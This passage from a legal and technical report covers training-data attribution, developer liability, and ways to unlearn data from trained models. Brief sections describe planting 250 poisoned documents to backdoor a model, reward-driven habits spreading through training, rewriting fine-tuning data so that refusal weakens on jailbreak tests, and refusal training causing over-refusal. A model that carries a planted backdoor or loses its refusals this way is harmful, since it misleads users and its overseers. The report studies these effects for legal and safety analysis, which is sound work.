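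OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward that tended to give higher scores to answers mentioning such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in later training data. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but it does not report a controlled retraining experiment, so the evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect.

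Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that responsibility for an AI system's behaviour follows from human decisions, even if nobody intended the result. He divides those decisions into five layers:

- choosing what the training should reward
- selecting the training data and correcting the model's behaviour
- deploying the system for a particular audience, with particular safeguards
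- giving the system instructions, as a user
- monitoring it after release and responding to harm

For each layer, a court would ask whose deliberate conduct was involved, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility they should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The die's maker chooses the odds but not any particular roll. The developer could therefore be responsible for a foreseeable category of harm even if nobody could have predicted the exact words.

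This approach suits training data because it treats selecting the data as the developer's act. Hilbert's table of responsible parties omits the writers of individual documents, although he does discuss companies that supply data. The developer is also better placed than a scattered group of writers to screen the data, test the model, keep records and buy insurance.

Hilbert accepts that shares will often be unclear when several companies build one system. He suggests borrowing from existing American schemes:

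| Scheme | How it handles uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Superfund | Polluters are liable and bear the burden of proving a smaller share |
| Vaccine injury fund | A tax on every dose pays for awards, and some injuries carry a presumption of causation |
| Nuclear insurance | Operators contribute to a common fund |

About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims without tracing their injuries to any training data.

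Hilbert proposes that courts presume a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer could rebut that presumption by proving that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Hilbert discloses in his paper that he has given expert testimony in ongoing litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

### Objections to developer liability

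Hilbert assigns more responsibility to people with more specific intentions, so his principle does not excuse someone who plants 250 documents to create a backdoor. In that case, the argument supports holding both the attacker and the developer liable. Joint and several liability would then let the victim collect full damages from the developer if nobody can find the attacker.

A developer deliberately chooses its training data, but it is not negligent for including a story whose effect no available test could detect. Hilbert answers that the category of harm may be foreseeable even if the mechanism is not. That is persuasive for chatbots that encourage self-harm, a risk developers know about. But if the category is as broad as "the model may misbehave", the foreseeability requirement would not exclude any harm.

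Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends, with qualifications, negligence over strict liability, which would make developers pay regardless of fault. One reason concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion faces a possible disaster that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of disaster, while a better one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk.

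The better programme costs an extra $40 million and reduces the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion, so under strict liability the programme reduces the developer's expected loss by only $25 million, which is less than the extra cost. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care escapes liability and avoids the whole expected loss of $50 million. It therefore has a reason to spend the $40 million if it expects a court to accept the better programme as reasonable care.

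To prove negligence, however, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not merely that its model did. Suppose a developer fails to screen its data and a poisoned document later leads to an injury. The developer could argue that the document would have passed the screen anyway, and the stress test with Claude suggests that this is possible.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax such requirements when they would block a whole class of reasonable claims. For example, if a company failed to give a warning, courts may presume that the victim would have followed it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and said that if conduct is wrongful because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the conduct caused it.

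Abraham and Sharkey similarly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can often judge whether a company's conduct or product design was reasonable without examining the model's internal workings. A victim might then need evidence of poor screening or testing rather than an attribution score for each document.

Liability may also discourage developers from using attribution. A company that traces a harmful behaviour to its data creates a record that victims can use against it, and if it then does nothing, it may face punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because evidence of causation would hurt the company more and the company could not offset it by showing that it had been careful. He concludes that lawsuits alone are inadequate and that regulators or neutral experts should check how developers investigate risks.

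### Known error rates

A party that wants to use attribution scores in an American federal court would normally need an expert witness. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert's methods to be reliable and the expert to apply them reliably to the facts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that help judges decide this, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

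No single error rate applies to attribution, because accuracy depends on the model, the data and the claim. A method that finds harmful examples in a small mixed dataset may be almost useless for accusing the author of one web page. Suppose a training set contains a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a method catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents will be poisoned.

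A judge should therefore ask for error rates from conditions close to those of the case. The expert could plant known examples in a copy of the training data, train a smaller model, and measure how often the method finds them and how often it wrongly flags other documents. To support a claim about causation, the expert would also need to remove the suspect documents and retrain. The parties should agree on the method before seeing any scores.

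A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would stop a party from presenting a table of attribution scores without showing that the software is reliable, but it would change little when an expert testifies, since Rule 702 already applies.

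### Access to the data and the model

An expert can run few of these tests without the developer's records. Goodfire, Paulo and colleagues, and Rosser and Lee could all study OLMo models because the models' developer publishes the weights and the training data. For a commercial model, a claimant would usually have to ask a court to order disclosure.

Even complete records do not show which document influenced which answer. In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a study for the European Parliament, Brando (2025) calls this the "traceability gap". He describes influence functions as a proof of concept that is not ready for large models. The later test on a model with 110 billion weights was too small to show that they are. Brando recommends that developers document their data sources and give outside auditors enough information to check them.

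The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and, for scraped websites, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

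The summary does not have to list individual pages or works, and it does not include the model's weights. A small website with 250 poisoned documents might not appear in it. Even if it did, the summary would not show whether those documents entered the training set. Developers must give the EU's AI Office more detailed documentation on request, but they have no such duty to victims.

Victims may get more help from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer would then have more reason than the claimant to produce an attribution study, to rebut the presumption.

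## Can attribution guide the removal of a contribution from a trained model?

Identifying the training data behind a problem does not remove that data's influence from the model, because no weight comes from a single document. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never trained it on the chosen data.

People ask for removal for different reasons, and attribution helps more with some than with others.

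| Aim | How to find the data | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a named person's or owner's data | Search for the name, website or file | The model matches one trained without the data |
| Stop a behaviour | Attribution, or a classifier that reads the data | The behaviour stops, whatever data remain |
| Undo an unlawful gain | Records of how the company got the data | The company keeps no benefit |

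A developer that has agreed to delete a newspaper's articles can look them up by web address. It needs attribution to find data only when someone objects to a model's behaviour and the data behind it is unknown. Once the developer knows which data to delete, attribution can also help to carry out or check the deletion.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing the effect of data on a model's weights from suppressing certain outputs. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing someone's address does not change the weights. Removing the effect of data also does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar outputs. An image generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him.

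### Exact removal

The most reliable way to remove a contribution is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This requires no attribution, but it is extremely expensive for a large model, and thousands of people may ask for deletion. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could handle many requests in one retraining run.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the cost with a method called SISA, which trains a model in separable parts:

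1. Divide the training data into "shards", with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

They tested it on image classifiers and shopping records, with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

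| Task | Deletion requests | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points |

The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate because more shards need retraining. If *K* requests fall at random on *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is *S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*]. With 20 shards, eight requests affect about 6.7 shards and 60 requests affect about 19. This fits the researchers' finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

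The large loss of accuracy on ImageNet occurred because each model was trained on only a small part of the data. The loss shrank to about 2 points when the models started from a model already trained on other images. But a developer that does this cannot use SISA to delete anything from the starting model.

The language-model design in *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the benefit of training on all the data. It starts with a frozen model trained on public text. Each data owner trains an extra module, or expert, on its own data, and a router assigns each token to particular experts. Deleting an expert and its router entry removes that owner's data completely without retraining, much like switching off components in the image-generator ensembles described earlier.

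The researchers used seven collections to stand in for private data, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. Their models had up to 37 billion weights and did 41% better than the public model on average across 31 tasks. However, a developer can remove only whole collections without retraining. Deleting one newspaper from the news expert would require retraining that expert, and any quotations from the newspaper in the Reddit collection or the public text would remain. A developer also has to choose this design before training, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

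### Approximate removal and the missing target

Most unlearning methods adjust the finished model. A common one, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, which raises the model's loss on them, but it is hard to know when to stop.

The earlier model that learns the mean of 2, 4 and 9 illustrates the problem. Its single weight is 5, and a model retrained without 9 would have a weight of 3. Gradient ascent on 9 lowers the weight from 5. The loss on 9 rises from 8 to 18 as the weight reaches 3, but nothing in the method stops the weight there. If the weight falls to 0, the loss on 9 is 40.5, and the model fits 2 and 4 worse than the retrained model would.

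Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the problem of missing targets. Their solution, datamodel matching, uses attribution to predict what a retrained model would output, and then fine-tunes the existing model to give those outputs. The prediction for each input is

target output = current output − the sum of the forgotten examples' estimated effects

In the example, the true effect of 9 on the mean is 2, so the target is 5 − 2 = 3. The influence function estimated the effect at only 1.33, which would give a target of 3.67 and leave a third of the effect in the model. How well the deletion works therefore depends on how accurate the attribution is.

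The researchers tested the method on two small image classifiers. They first fine-tuned the classifiers using real outputs from retrained models, which came close to matching full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training a new model from scratch took more than 60% of the computation of full retraining to do as well on the forgotten images. Using predicted outputs instead worked nearly as well. Several earlier unlearning methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

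The 5% excludes the computation needed for attribution, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time requirement. They estimated their datamodels from between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models. If 10,000 such training runs each took as much computation as a full retraining, and each deletion then saved 95% of a retraining, the method would save computation overall only after about 10,500 separate requests. Results with TRAK, which took a thousandth of the computation, were worse but still better than those of the earlier methods.

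One experiment is relevant to deleting an artist's catalogue or one person's posts. To remove a random set of images, the method needed only each image's effect on the model's output for that same image, but for a set of related images it also needed their effects on one another. A contributor's works usually resemble each other, so an attribution method that scores each work in isolation would be a poor guide to removing them.

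Georgiev and colleagues tested classifiers with only a few categories, not language models. A language model has many thousands of possible tokens at each step, and predicting an output for each would take a great deal of computation. They also tested only one deletion at a time. After many deletions, the model might change so much that the datamodels would no longer describe it.

### Attribution as a training signal

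An approach for language models that takes less computation is to reward a model for answers that are not attributable to the deleted source. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, call their version DareU. They train a small classifier to predict which data owner a text comes from. They then train the model to answer questions about the unwanted data in ways the classifier is less likely to attribute to that owner. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's answers about other data close to what they were.

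They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers, then tried to remove 400 of them from the model. The table shows how much of the correct answers' wording each model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Forgotten questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained without the 400 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained to reply "I don't know" | 0.03 | 0.80 |
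| DareU | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted data. That model would still answer some of the forgotten questions correctly, so a score of zero on them is a failure. Gradient ascent destroyed the model, which in one example only repeated the word "keen". Training the model to say "I don't know" can reveal whose data the developer deleted, because it refuses questions about them.

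DareU took 471 seconds, while retraining took 1,224. It did less well on a longer task, continuing abstracts of scientific papers. It scored 0.46 on the abstracts it was meant to remove, while the retrained model scored 0.17, so much of the unwanted text probably remained.

The classifier identified the right owner 88% of the time, but it measures only resemblance. An answer that gave the owner's facts in a different style might get a low score even though the model had learned them from that owner.

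### Tests that mislead, and knowledge that returns

A developer that says it has deleted someone's data needs evidence. One common test is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a text was in its training data. The attack is usually scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. In Lu and colleagues' question-and-answer experiment, it scored 0.997 against the retrained model, which had never seen the forgotten questions. It was probably detecting a difference in style between those questions and the ones used for comparison. A regulator relying on this test would have wrongly accused the developer of failing to delete the data.

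A bad unlearning method can also pass a test. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers at random treats forgotten images and new images alike, so it would pass a test that only measures the difference between them. They instead compare each unlearned model's outputs with those of models retrained without the data. This test is better, but it requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. For a large model, a developer could at least run the comparison on a smaller version.

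Even a model that passes an unlearning test may still hold the information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that further training on harmless data can restore forgotten content, and identifies similar sentence structure in the two sets of text as an overlooked cause. The harmless data do not contain the forgotten content, so the model must still have held some of it. Developers update their models regularly, and anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, so this could happen without any attempt to recover the data.

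Leaving data out from the start seems to have a more lasting effect than removing its influence after training. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 300 million tokens of papers on that subject. The filtered models improved on a test of such knowledge but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline.

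Many chatbots also search documents and keep notes on earlier conversations, so an article deleted from the weights may remain in a search index or a stored note. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing the model alone is not enough to establish that information is gone from such systems, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

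### Why a behaviour can survive a perfect deletion

Suppose 100 documents state the same fact, and the author of one wants that document deleted. A model retrained without it would still output the fact, so the author may think the deletion failed even though it succeeded. The unchanged model would already match the retrained one exactly on questions about this fact, while gradient ascent might remove a fact the model should keep.

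Lu and colleagues saw the same effect in their retrained model, where the probability assigned to the correct answers varied widely between the forgotten questions, depending on how well the remaining data explained each one. The right level of forgetting therefore differs between documents.

A behaviour can also survive because the model learned it at an earlier stage. Rosser and Lee found that removing the highest-ranked fine-tuning examples rarely worked better than removing random ones. They repeated part of their experiment on an earlier version of the model, which had not yet been trained on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Removing the highest-ranked examples was somewhat more effective on this version, especially for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. This supports their suspicion that the intermediate training had already taught the model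 much of its behaviour.

They also tried stripping the bold formatting from training documents instead of removing the documents, but the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. This result is surprising and comes from one small experiment, so someone should repeat it before relying on it.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Training on coding problems alone did not teach the model to refuse, but adding the quarter of the data that ranked highest for refusal did. Attribution is most useful for removal in cases like this, where the rest of the data does not also teach the behaviour.

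### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Luo and colleagues found that rewriting influential examples changed how often a model admits a question has no answer. They ran a similar test on refusals. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, either those that influence functions predicted would most strengthen refusal or a random sample. They deleted the examples or replaced the answers, then retrained OLMo 2 7B. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on two tests of harmful requests.

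| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Deleting the influential examples weakened refusal slightly less than deleting random ones, the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting the influential examples' answers to comply weakened refusal greatly, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples did so almost as much, so most of the effect there must have come from the new answers. Selecting examples by influence score did help on HarmBench, and when the new answers were refusals.

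Rewriting to refuse also made the model refuse too many harmless requests that sound dangerous, which lowered its score on a test of such requests from 0.52 to 0.25.

Rewriting does not satisfy a request for deletion, because a model that behaves better afterwards may still contain everything it learned from the original data.

### The right to erasure

Bogen and colleagues report that machine learning researchers often assume the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models as well as training data, but that this is still disputed. They think it would be an extreme reading of the law to require deleting a whole model at one person's request, because the model also depends on the data of thousands of other people.

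The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed part of this question in a December 2024 opinion. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case.

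This test depends more on memorisation than on influence. A person's posts may have shaped a model's general style without leaving anything that identifies them, while a model may have memorised a home address from one page. Trying to extract the information therefore checks compliance more directly than an attribution score does.

It may also be hard to decide what to delete. Personal data include what other people have written about someone, so deleting only that person's own posts may leave their address in the model. A search for the name will find most of the relevant pages. Attribution could help find the rest, such as a page that identifies someone by their job and town.

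If a developer broke data protection law during training, authorities can, under the Board's opinion, order it to erase the unlawfully used data. Where that is not possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, an authority should consider the combined effect of all the unlawfully used data. A developer might reasonably argue that deleting a model is excessive when one person's data had almost no effect on it. But the same argument, applied to each person separately, would also protect a developer that had unlawfully used the data of a million people.

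### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models without measuring how much any data contributed to them. In 2021, it settled a case alleging that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to make similar deletions under a 2022 settlement over data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

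These orders aim to undo a gain, so they do not need attribution. The company must give up whatever it built with the data, even if it could have built something similar lawfully. This rule is simple to enforce and a strong deterrent. But the orders came from settlements about specialised products, so they are weak precedents for a general-purpose model trained mostly on lawful data. Deleting such a model because a small part of its data was unlawful would destroy far more value than the company gained from that part.

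### Do the weights contain copies?

Copyright owners might be able to demand the deletion of a model if the model itself is an infringing copy. Two European courts differed on whether a model can be an infringing copy in rulings issued within a week of each other in November 2025. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* compares the two rulings.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because the models could reproduce them almost word for word. The judges compared this to lossy compression, which also stores an imperfect version of the original, although the models did not store the lyrics as ordinary files. They looked at what the models could do without the filters OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

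In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that an image generator did not store its training images. The developer had trained it outside the UK, so Getty relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". The judge held that a model cannot be an infringing copy if it is not a copy and does not contain one.

The rulings conflict partly because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce lyrics, while the London court had none that the model had memorised any particular work. An English court might decide differently if a model were shown to reproduce a photograph. Neither ruling is final. Clifford Chance hopes that an appeal will clarify the Munich decision, and in December 2025 the London judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

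American judges have not settled the question. In *Bartz*, the court assumed for the sake of argument that the model kept a compressed copy of each book, but gave weight to the filters that stopped users from seeing any of it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter would not be enough, because the copy is still in the model. Unlearning might be enough if it made the lyrics impossible to reconstruct, but a developer would have to show that further training could not bring them back.

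### Can later removal cure unlawful copying?

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that even perfect unlearning does not remove liability for unlawful training. They deliberately assume the best case, in which the unlearned model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the data. Their argument then has several parts:

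- Copyright infringement is complete when someone makes an unauthorised copy. A developer copies works when it downloads them and again when it loads them into memory for training. A thief who returns stolen goods has still stolen them.
- The weights are a stable file, and a work may still be recoverable from them by technical means.
- Licences and website terms may forbid the use of data even where copyright law allows it.
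- Training on the data may have saved the developer money and brought its product to market sooner, and deleting the data later does not take back that advantage.

The strongest point is that unlearning changes the model but cannot undo copying that has already happened. But the argument assumes that unlicensed training infringes copyright, which courts are still deciding. If training on lawfully bought books is fair use, as the court held in *Bartz*, there is no infringement to cure.

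The best-case assumption does not fully resolve the point about the weights. If the two models give identical outputs, nobody can extract more of a work from one than from the other by prompting them. Retraining from scratch would leave nothing to recover, but without it the work could still be recoverable by examining the weights or by further training. The experiments on relearning suggest that recovery by further training is a real possibility.

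Removal may affect what a court orders even if it cannot change whether the developer infringed. Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that later measures may limit the damages. A judge would also have less reason to order a developer to destroy a model that no longer contains the work. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

Suppose a catalogue accounts for 2% of the profit from a model that earns $50 million a year. The developer removes the catalogue completely after two years and sells the model for another three. The owner's share of the profits would be $2 million instead of $5 million. The owner could argue for more by claiming that the catalogue had attracted customers in the first two years who then stayed. Either way, the court would still need attribution to establish the 2% figure and set the amount.

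Data protection law can be more lenient. According to the European Data Protection Board, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the breach should not make later use of the model unlawful. The authorities can still punish the breach.
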